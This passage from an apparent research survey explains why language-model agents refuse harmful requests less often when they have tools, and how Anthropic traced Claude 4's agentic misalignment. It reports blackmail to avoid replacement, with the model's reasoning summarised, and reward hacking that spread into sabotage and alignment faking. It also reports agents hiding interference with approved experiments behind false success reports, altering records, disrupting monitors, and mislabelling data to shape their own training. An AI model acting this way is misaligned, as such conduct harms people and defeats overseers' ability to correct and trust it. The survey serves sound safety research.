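| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

The 66 per cent gap therefore comes from one model under pressure. Command R called a tool on only 11 per cent of harmful requests, and every one of those runs was unsafe, so its low figure doesn't mean that it chose its actions more carefully.

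The comparison has a weakness, because the tool prompts named specific tools and the chat prompts didn't. Some models might have complied in chat too if the requests had been worded as they were in the tool prompts.

### How researchers measure a refusal signal

As a model reads, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in chat models depends heavily on one direction in the space of activations. To find it, Gupta and colleagues recorded activations just before the model's reply, averaged them separately for harmful and harmless chat prompts, and subtracted one average from the other. They then scored new prompts by how far their activations extend in that direction:

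$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}, \qquad s = h \cdot \hat{r}$$

Here $\mu$ is an average activation, $\hat{r}$ is the direction scaled to length 1, $h$ is the new prompt's activation and $s$ is its score, or projection. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If harmful prompts average (4, 1) and harmless ones average (1, −3), the difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $\hat{r}$ is (0.6, 0.8). A new prompt with activation (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. If adding tools changed its activation to (1, 0), the score would fall to 0.6.

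Because the averages compare harmful with harmless requests, the score may partly measure whether the model recognises harm rather than whether it will refuse. To check this, Gupta and colleagues computed a second direction by comparing harmful requests the models had refused with harmful requests they had answered. The two directions were similar, with cosine similarities between 0.69 and 0.86, where 1 means identical.

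When tools were present, the average score on harmful requests fell in four of the five models and barely changed in Llama. In all five, a low score helped predict an unsafe call. A randomly chosen unsafe run has a lower score than a randomly chosen safe run 76 to 86 per cent of the time, depending on the model. This figure is called the AUC, and chance would give 50 per cent.

### What restoring the signal changed

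A low score could accompany unsafe calls without causing them. To test this, Gupta and colleagues changed the activation in the tool version so that its score matched the chat version:

$$h' = h_{\text{tools}} + (s_{\text{chat}} - s_{\text{tools}})\,\hat{r}$$

In the example, this adds 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) to (1, 0), giving (1.84, 1.12), which again scores 2.0. The table shows what share of each model's unsafe calls this prevented and how it prevented them.

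| Model | Unsafe calls prevented | Model made a safe call | Model made no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 9% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 34% | 6% | 29% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 90% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13% | 3% | 9% |

Gemma is the exception, but it had only about 40 unsafe calls to begin with, and when one was prevented, the model almost always made no call at all. Of the runs in which the models still called a tool, 80 to 96 per cent remained unsafe. The signal evidently has more effect on whether a model acts than on which action it chooses.

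The low figures for the other four models don't rule out weakened refusal as the main cause. The intervention changed only one number at one layer, while refusal may depend on several directions and layers. Llama's score had hardly fallen, so there was little to restore. In Llama and Command R, the direction computed from tool prompts was also quite different from the chat direction, so the researchers may have restored the wrong signal. Even in chat, the direction controlled refusal better in some models than in others. Adding it to harmless prompts made Qwen refuse a third of them but had almost no effect on Mistral or Gemma.

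*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) studied eight open-weight models and found that a direction computed in chat still separated harmful from harmless requests when tools were present, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.91. However, it took a much higher harm score for the models to refuse with tools than in chat. They had mostly recognised the harm, so misunderstanding the request can't be the main reason they complied.

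Closed models still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones when they have tools. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 started a tool call on 21 to 44 per cent of harmful requests and 93 to 99 per cent of harmless ones.

### Which part of the context weakens refusal

Rodríguez and colleagues gave their models harmful tasks from AgentHarm and changed the context in steps. They first added a system prompt that described the model as an agent, without giving it any tools. They then made the tools visible but told the model to answer in ordinary English, and finally told it to carry out the task. The table gives refusal rates:

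| Model | Chat | Agent system prompt | Tools visible | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 96% | 55% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89% | 97% | 72% | 61% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97% | 99% | 79% | 54% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 97% | 81% | 30% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 73% | 81% | 64% | 45% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94% | 94% | 87% | 78% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 95% | 92% | 86% | 67% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 98% | 89% | 79% |

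The agent system prompt made little difference. Making tools visible lowered refusal in every model and accounted for 23 to 62 per cent of the total drop. A language model judged the chat replies, while in the tool conditions the researchers checked for specific tool calls, so part of the gap may come from this difference in scoring.

Tool definitions contain both a description of what each tool does and the JSON notation around it. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, tested the two separately. They took 400 harmful requests, had a model rewrite each into a harmless one that was otherwise as similar as possible, and measured how well the refusal direction from chat told the two groups apart. In the plain-text version of the definitions, the invented session's `shell` tool would look roughly like this:

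```
shell(command)
- Run a command and return what it prints.
```

In another version, they kept the JSON but replaced the names and descriptions with pronounceable nonsense words. The table gives the AUC for each context:

| Context | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Role description added | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Tool-use instructions added | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
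| JSON tool definitions added | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Definitions in plain text instead | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| JSON with nonsense words instead | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |
| Chat, padded to the same length | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |

The role description had almost no effect on average, the tool-use instructions lowered the AUC by about 0.04, and the JSON definitions lowered it by a further 0.10. Length explains little of the drop, since the padded chat scored much higher than the full agent context. Writing the definitions in plain text instead of JSON brought the AUC back to about its level without them.

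Nonsense words in the tool definitions made little difference to refusal, although no model can have seen those tools before. This is evidence that unfamiliar definitions are not what weakens refusal. Pan and colleagues suggest instead that training on tool use has taught models to treat JSON definitions as a cue to act, and that the format weakens refusal because the models know it well.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether JSON notation changes behaviour. In Llama-3.1-8B, they cancelled the average change that JSON causes in the activations, without altering the prompt. At a moderate strength, refusals of harmful requests rose from 5 to 47.5 per cent, while 7.5 per cent of outputs became invalid. They also built a safeguard that needs no access to activations. The model first reads the tool definitions in plain text and judges whether the request is safe. It receives the JSON definitions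 only if it decides to proceed.

| Model | Refusals without a check | Check with JSON | Check with plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 6% | 72% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11% | 37% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40% | 71% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39% | 66% | 57% |

On average, the safeguard raised refusals of AgentHarm's harmful tasks from 24 to 71 per cent, but nearly half of that gain came from the extra check rather than from using plain text instead of JSON. Plain text greatly increased refusals by the small Llama model and modestly increased Gemini's, but GPT-5.4 mini refused less often with it. The effect of JSON may therefore be mainly a problem for smaller models.

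Neither study measured how tool output affects refusal. Refusal had already weakened before any tool returned anything, so tool output can't be necessary for the weakening, though it could add to it.

### How a history of tool use affects refusal

If tool output wears down refusal, agents should become less safe as it builds up. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, found the opposite. In their benchmark, an agent completes between 0 and 20 ordinary tasks, such as checking a balance or reading an email, and then receives one of 400 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of those requests on which the agent did nothing harmful:

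| Model | No earlier tasks | 1 task | 5 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.7 | 38.8 | 55.1 | 57.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.6 | 46.2 | 53.2 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1 | 45.6 | 57.6 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 59.1 | 62.2 | 74.8 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.1 | 60.2 | 62.8 | 67.4 |
| Gemma 4 4B | 61.8 | 67.7 | 72.0 | 75.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 82.9 | 87.7 | 90.0 | 91.8 |

All seven models became safer after earlier tasks, by 9 to 52 points. The same kind of history also made them safer on AgentHarm, by 23 points on average. A safety instruction in the system prompt raised the scores, but usually left a gap between models with and without earlier tasks. With that instruction, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 14.8 per cent with no earlier tasks to 87.4 per cent after 20.

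The improvement doesn't seem to come from the tool output itself. When Sun and colleagues kept the earlier requests but replaced the agent's work with a short agreeable sentence, Llama-3.3-70B scored 86 per cent after 20 tasks, compared with 62 per cent after real tool use. With empty responses, it scored 75 per cent. But an agent can score well by doing nothing. After a history of agreeable sentences, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the multi-turn tasks in BFCL, the function-calling benchmark, fell from 66 to 53 per cent, apparently because it had learned from the history to answer without calling tools. A history of real tool use did not cause this drop, so the gains from it are more convincing.

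The researchers think a series of ordinary tasks puts the model into a more careful "agent persona", but they don't test this directly. A harmful request may also stand out more after a run of harmless ones.

Tool use can have the opposite effect when it comes after the harmful request. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models harmful requests with images, with and without tools for zooming, tagging, reading text and running code. With tools, the average rate of failed refusals rose from 32.3 to 38.0 per cent. The rate rose in every model, for example from 13.6 to 18.1 per cent in Claude Opus 4.6 and from 14.6 to 16.8 per cent in GPT-5.4.

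Failures were more common in runs with more tool calls. This may be partly because a model that has decided to refuse has no reason to examine the image, so it makes fewer calls. The researchers' experiments are more informative. Repeating the original request and image just before the final answer lowered the failure rate by 7.6 per cent on average, which fits their idea that a request loses influence as tool results accumulate after it. Replacing the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image hardly changed the failure rate (34.2 per cent compared with 34.0), so the content of the output mattered little. However, both tools returned ordinary images, so the test doesn't show whether the same is true of logs or JSON.

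The two findings are compatible because the tool use comes at different points. In the benchmark by Sun and colleagues, the harmful request comes last, after tool use on other tasks. In the image tests, the model calls the tools while already working on the harmful request. A history of ordinary tasks therefore appears to make agents safer, while further steps on a harmful task may make them less safe. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark of long tool-using runs, likewise found that some agents first refused an unsafe task and later completed it, though this was rare in the strongest models.

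Length alone has no consistent effect on refusal. *When Refusals Fail* tested models on AgentHarm tasks with up to 200,000 random tokens added. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 to 40 per cent, while GPT-5's stayed high throughout. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80 per cent, but the paper is inconsistent about how far. Its summary gives 10 per cent, while its results section gives about half the starting value. Grok also failed every harmless task at 200,000 tokens, so its lower refusal rate may be part of a general breakdown. Because random tokens are also very unfamiliar text, these results don't show a consistent effect of unfamiliarity either.

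### Unfamiliar input, written refusals and pressure to finish

Unfamiliar formats do not explain most of these results well. Refusal weakens before any tool output arrives, nonsense tool definitions do no more damage than real ones, and a longer history of ordinary tool use makes agents safer. Training on tool use can even make a model behave worse. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), fine-tuning a Llama model on harmless tool-use runs raised its rate of leaking information in a test scenario from 4.6 to 15.5 per cent.

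A model may have seen a great deal of JSON in pretraining and many tool calls in post-training, but few harmful requests that it could carry out with a tool. If its safety training consisted mainly of chat, it may have learned to write refusals without learning to avoid harmful tool calls. Anthropic has similarly attributed some of Claude 4's behaviour to safety data that came only from chat.

The clearest evidence for such a habit comes from runs in which a model's words and actions conflict. Cartagena and Teixeira tested six frontier models in February 2026 and found that every model, in some runs, refused a request in its final message although it had made the forbidden tool call. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 written refusals (79 per cent) came in runs where it had made the forbidden call, compared with 7 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. In some runs,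 GPT-5.2 blanked out private data in its reply but included the real values in its tool calls.

Some of these conflicts may be late refusals rather than signs that the model's words and actions follow separate rules. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the message that came after all the tool calls, so a model could have fetched the data, seen that it was private and only then refused. The blanked-out replies are harder to explain as late refusals.

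Pressure to finish the task is another possible explanation. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) simulated a bank with a $1,000 limit per transfer and a rule against splitting payments. They gave Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B the same requests and rules with and without a transfer tool. In chat, Llama never suggested breaking the rules. Mistral did so in 2 to 18 per cent of replies in three of the five categories, although the paper's summary reports perfect compliance for both models.

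With the tool, Llama broke the rules or tried to in 63 per cent of ordinary requests and 85 per cent of requests in its worst category. Mistral followed the rules in all ordinary requests but broke them or tried to in 76 per cent of requests in its worst category. In one case, one model refused in chat to move $2,000, but with the tool it sent $1,000 twice. The requests were for routine work, so the model may have been trying to complete the job despite the rule.

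Pressure to finish a task does not seem to be the main cause, since it should have made violations more common when requests were urgent. Llama's violation rate was only 12 per cent when the request described an emergency, far below its rate for ordinary requests. Gupta and colleagues also found that pressured wording widened the gap in only two of five models. Rodríguez and colleagues found that direct instructions to use tools lower refusal, but willingness to follow instructions is different from pressure to finish a task.

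The explanation that best fits the evidence is therefore that refusal is a habit tied to written replies. In smaller models, the cue from tool definitions probably contributes too. But the studies compare finished models, and Rodríguez and colleagues say that their study can't show which stage of training created the gap.

Changing the training data is a more direct test. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on AgentAlign, a dataset of 18,749 examples that combines refusals of harmful agent tasks with ordinary tool-use runs. The model became much safer on all three safety benchmarks, as expected if it had lacked refusal training for agent tasks. But its accuracy on BFCL's multi-turn tasks fell from 64 to 17 per cent, because it largely stopped calling tools. It had learned to avoid acting more than it had learned to tell harmful actions from harmless ones. The experiment used one small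 model and one dataset, so a different mixture of examples might avoid much of this loss.

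## What Anthropic found behind the agentic misalignment of Claude 4

The refusal studies compared finished models, mostly without access to their training data. Anthropic has this data for its own models. Claude 4, released in May 2025, blackmailed people in simulated office work, and Anthropic's researchers then changed parts of the safety training and measured the effect. These experiments come closer than any others to testing whether unfamiliar input causes an agent to misbehave.

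### An email agent facing replacement

Anthropic described the test in the system card for Claude 4, the safety report that came with the models. In the test, Claude Opus 4 works as an assistant at a fictional company and can read its emails. The emails show that a new AI system will soon replace the model, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The system prompt includes an instruction to consider the long-term consequences of the model's actions for its goals.

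Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer cancelled the replacement. It did so in 84 per cent of runs even when, according to the emails, the new system was more capable and shared its values. The designers had deliberately limited its options to blackmail or accepting replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

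Researchers call this behaviour agentic misalignment, meaning that an agent takes harmful actions on its own initiative, often to protect itself or its goals. The emails are in ordinary English, so the test resembles the inbox example from the start, with familiar text in an unfamiliar situation.

### Three possible causes

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) considers three explanations for the misalignment. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded it, or training for other abilities might have generalised badly. The safety training might also have had gaps, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave.

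Anthropic concluded that the third possible cause was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety data was chat without tool use, which had been enough while people mostly used the models for chat.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, describes one test of these explanations. The researchers put a small model through a reduced version of post-training that focused on safety data. The misalignment rate fell slightly and levelled off early. If the safety training had been rewarding blackmail, the rate should have risen, so the first explanation looks unlikely.

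The second explanation is harder to dismiss. Kutasov and colleagues also saw alignment improve during RL, but they used only tasks meant to teach harmlessness. Neither experiment shows how training on coding and other skills affected Claude 4.

### What the training examples had to contain

The researchers first tried to fix the misalignment by training on scenarios like the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competing AI system. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of responses. The table gives the model's average rate of misbehaviour across tests for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

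| Added training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Chat advice on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

For the second row, a language model checked that the assistant resisted temptation in every transcript. For the third, the researchers also told the assistant to think carefully about its role, honesty and society's rules while writing its responses, then removed this instruction before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets, but it was more likely to explain its reasons in the third row.

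The model in the second row trained on 30 million tokens of scenarios very similar in structure to the test, but this removed only about a third of the misbehaviour. If the main problem had been an unfamiliar kind of context, the improvement should have been much larger.

The advice data in the last row is quite different in form. A user faces a dilemma and asks what to do, and the assistant only answers. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. The assistant discusses the risks but leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid. This set did as well as one 28 times larger that closely resembled the test. (The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* says it reduced misalignment to zero, but the detailed results imply about 1 per cent.)

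The model trained on the advice data also did best on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of behaviour than these tests. Anthropic had trained one of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on scenarios like those in the tests. That model almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on test-like scenarios.

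In the last step of making the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to better fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Chat about ethics wasn't enough by itself, since the misalignment rate was 19 per cent without this step. The format was the same with and without the rewriting, so the improvement came from what the answers said.

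The advice data also resembled the test more in subject than in form. The researchers started from a description of the behaviour that worried them, an AI taking extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked for principles that applied to that behaviour. The result shows that a model can apply a lesson from chat to tool use, but chat data on unrelated ethical questions might not have the same effect.

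### Documents and stories about well-behaved AI

Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude 4 treated the test prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI character in such a story would probably do, based on the science fiction in its pretraining data. If they are right, changing the model's expectations about AI characters should change its behaviour, even without new examples of how to act as an assistant.

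Anthropic tested this with synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), in which a model trains on generated text that resembles pretraining data. A base model wrote stories about AI systems that acted in line with Claude's constitution. The stories were clearly fictional and did not target blackmail or the other test scenarios. A model trained on 14 million tokens of these stories, and then given ordinary chat training, misbehaved significantly less often than one given only the chat training.

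Larger collections helped more. A mixture of stories and documents about the constitution, such as invented blog posts and podcast transcripts, lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The researchers also added about 12,000 stories describing how a character set boundaries or stayed calm in a difficult conversation, which reduced misbehaviour by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. They don't know whether the psychological detail mattered or whether any stories about kind AI systems would have worked.

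The benefit also lasted through RL on harmlessness tasks. Models that had trained on the documents started with better scores and kept their lead.

An experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) suggests how documents might do this. Two copies of a small Llama model trained on different documents. The first copy's documents explained a preference for certain cheeses by their affordability, and the second's explained the same preference by American values. Both copies then trained on identical chats expressing that preference, but because of the documents they learned different things from them. The first came to favour cheaper options in art and fashion, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

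Li and colleagues then applied the method to agentic misalignment in two open-weight models. The documents explained, for instance, why fear of being shut down can distort judgment. The chat data contained only single-turn conversations, while in the tests the model was in charge of a company's email and worked with long contexts and tools.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
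| Chat examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then chat examples | 5% | 7% |

In this experiment, neither the documents nor the chat examples alone came close to the result of the two together. But with up to 80,000 chat examples, Qwen3-32B reached almost zero without the documents, as long as the examples included reasoning. Enough chat data of the right kind can evidently change what a model does with tools, even when the data contains no tool use.

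### How strong is the evidence for a pretraining habit?

In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less often when the prompt called it Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name. Kutasov and colleagues infer that safety training had shaped a character called Claude, and that under another name the model relied more on its general expectations of AI systems. The model still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, so detachment from this character can't fully explain the misbehavior.

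Other developers' experiments give mixed support. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied how much of the data discussed AI behaviour. Adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered misalignment scores from 45 to 9 per cent, and adding documents about misaligned AI raised them. Post-training weakened both effects but didn't remove them.

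OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, applied the same kind of documents to a larger model, similar in size to o4-mini. One copy trained on about 340 million tokens about aligned AI, another on a similar amount about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through reasoning training without safety training. The copies differed as expected on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but their average scores on agentic tests, such as impossible coding tasks, were not significantly different.

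The blackmail test was a partial exception. The copy trained on text about aligned AI did best, but the copy trained on text about misaligned AI also did better than the copy trained on neither. A simple version of the pretraining explanation would predict that the misaligned-AI text would make the model do worse. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment in any form may make the subject more prominent to the model.

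The two companies' results aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's documents described a particular character and its reasons, and chat training then taught the model to play that character. OpenAI's documents described various fictional AI systems, and no safety training followed. Documents may need later training to connect them to the assistant. That would also fit the results from the Qwen models.

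### Was the format unfamiliar?

Two findings favour an explanation based on format. Claude 4's safety data contained almost no tool use, and adding tools to that data helped. Kutasov and colleagues started with RL tasks in which a user makes a harmful request or tries to get round the model's safeguards, usually with a short system prompt or none. They kept the users' messages the same but added tool definitions and longer, more varied system prompts, some of which described a situation where helping might be acceptable. When they mixed these tasks with the original ones, the model improved faster on the misalignment tests.

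The effect may be modest. The researchers write in the introduction that this training substantially reduced agentic misalignment, but in the results section they call the improvement small, though significant. They also changed the tools and the system prompts together, so either could have caused the improvement. Training one model with only the tools added and another with only the new system prompts would separate their effects.

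If the tools did cause the improvement, the model may well have learned that safety rules still apply when tools are available, which models in the refusal studies often seemed not to have learned. It probably didn't learn to read tool output better. The tools were never useful for answering the request, so the model had little reason to call them, and the training data would have contained few tool results.

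The evidence against the format explanation is stronger. Training on advice in plain chat greatly reduced misbehaviour in tests with tools, while training on 30 million tokens of well-behaved transcripts in nearly the same format as the tests had little effect. Changing the AI's name changed the result even though the prompt's layout stayed the same. The model also seems to have understood what it read. In a run that Kutasov and colleagues quote, it identified the affair as leverage, noted that using it could count as blackmail, and decided that its assigned goal mattered more.

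Claude 4 was already a working coding agent, so tool calls and their results can't have been new to it, and the gap was in its safety training.

More data in an agent's format doesn't necessarily fill that gap. The harmless tool-use runs that made a Llama model leak more information came from *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, which used one of Anthropic's test scenarios. The study also tried a public dataset, runs with harmful actions, and copies of those runs with the harmful actions removed:

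| Fine-tuning data | Leaking rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| ToolACE, a public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
| Harmless runs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless runs written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Runs with harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same runs with the harmful actions removed | 24.6% |

None of these datasets made the model safer, although all of them gave it more practice with tools. The last four datasets were similar in structure, yet their leaking rates ranged from 11.0 to 24.9 per cent. The model probably picked up tendencies from whichever model wrote the runs, including some that are hard to detect in any single action. The experiment used one prompt for each test and runs without written reasoning, so the effect might be smaller with realistic training data.

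### Misalignment learned from coding tasks

A different experiment has produced bad generalisation from other training, the explanation that Kutasov and colleagues tested least. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with RL on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating, for example by ending the program before any test ran. Getting a reward without doing the task is called reward hacking. Once the model had learned to do this, it also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to wider misbehaviour emergent misalignment.

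The researchers then gave the model standard safety training based on chat. It behaved well in tests that resembled chat, but some misalignment remained in agentic tasks. More varied safety training removed it. Preventing the hacking also worked, as did telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting.

The gap between chat and tool use looks like the one in Claude 4, but here the misbehaviour came from RL. The agentic tests may also have triggered it by resembling the coding tasks where the model had learned to cheat. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of trigger directly in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on harmless chats mixed with code that contained hidden security flaws. When a fifth of the data was insecure code, the models almost never gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions.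 But when a system prompt told them to write the answer as a Python string, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2 per cent.

The effect also persisted when the models were trained on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless chat examples. In this case, format affects behaviour because it appeared in the harmful training data. Other features of such data, such as its topic, can have the same effect. After training on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave some misaligned answers about fishing trips and none about road trips.

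Cheating on coding tasks doesn't always lead to wider misalignment. The UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce Anthropic's result with open models in Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models learned about the cheats either from the prompt or from synthetic documents. They usually learned to cheat, though the two gpt-oss models failed to when they had only the documents. The table shows how often some of the most affected models gave misaligned responses:

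| Model and source of the cheats | General questions | Questions about its goals and behaviour | Monitor disruption | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 2.1% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 18.0% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7.0% | 27.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, prompt | 1.3% | 1.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 7B, documents | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
| Olmo 32B, documents | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% |

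The last two columns are scenarios in which the model could use what it learned to stop a new monitoring system or to frame a human colleague. Most of the misbehaviour appeared in these scenarios, and little appeared in answers to direct questions. This fits the pattern in Anthropic's study, but the scenarios also give the model a stronger temptation than a question does. Some of the effect may not come from cheating. Synthetic documents raised the misalignment of two models before any RL, and a version of Olmo 7B that couldn't cheat during RL also became slightly more misaligned.

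In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which made cheating the easiest way to pass. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned across a wide set of evaluations, and inoculation prompting prevented this.

They also tried to get the same protection from documents. Before RL, they trained the model on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke more favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after RL it was more misaligned than models that had never read the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 against their 0.25 to 0.36. Jose and Stastny think documents can add a new association but struggle to overturn an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. Kutasov and colleagues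 don't claim that their documents would protect a model trained on tasks that reward cheating.

RL can teach some models to cheat without making them broadly misaligned. Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b became frequent reward hackers after RL on a wide range of coding tasks, with no synthetic documents or hints about the cheats. Yet their scores on Anthropic's misalignment tests stayed near zero, apart from one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. Both models do become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. The cheats in RL may have been so varied that the models learned a set of tricks instead of a general character, or the training may have been too weak.

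### What newer models do

According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the original blackmail test. These scores may depend partly on the models recognising the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) reports that when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals that it was being evaluated, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent. Sonnet 4.5 was one of the models that Anthropic had trained on similar scenarios.

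Lynch and colleagues also looked for new failures in models from six developers. In one scenario, a research agent objects to an experiment its team has approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. In one of those 11, it replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported success. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered in 13 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 11, but both always told the team. In another scenario, a company founder wants to hide a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered the records in all 20 runs and Sonnet 4.6 in none.

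The researchers refined each scenario against particular models until it produced a failure, so these figures aren't a fair ranking of the models. They do show that a perfect score on one test doesn't rule out related behaviour elsewhere.

One of Anthropic's experiments is directly relevant to format and used no tools. Claude models read 18 records in which another AI had refused, on ethical grounds, to do something it was instructed to do, such as help with mass surveillance. The models had to label whether the AI had followed its instructions, and the correct answer was always no. In one version, Anthropic told the models in the prompt that records labelled "non-compliant" would be used to train future models not to behave that way. In another, it told them this about records labelled "compliant".

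Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 per cent of cases in the first version and 16.7 per cent in the second. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 74.4 and 3.3 per cent. In their written reasoning, models often acknowledged the refusal and then chose the false label to protect behaviour they considered right. Both versions used the same records and task format, so the difference came from the prompt's description of how the labels would be used.
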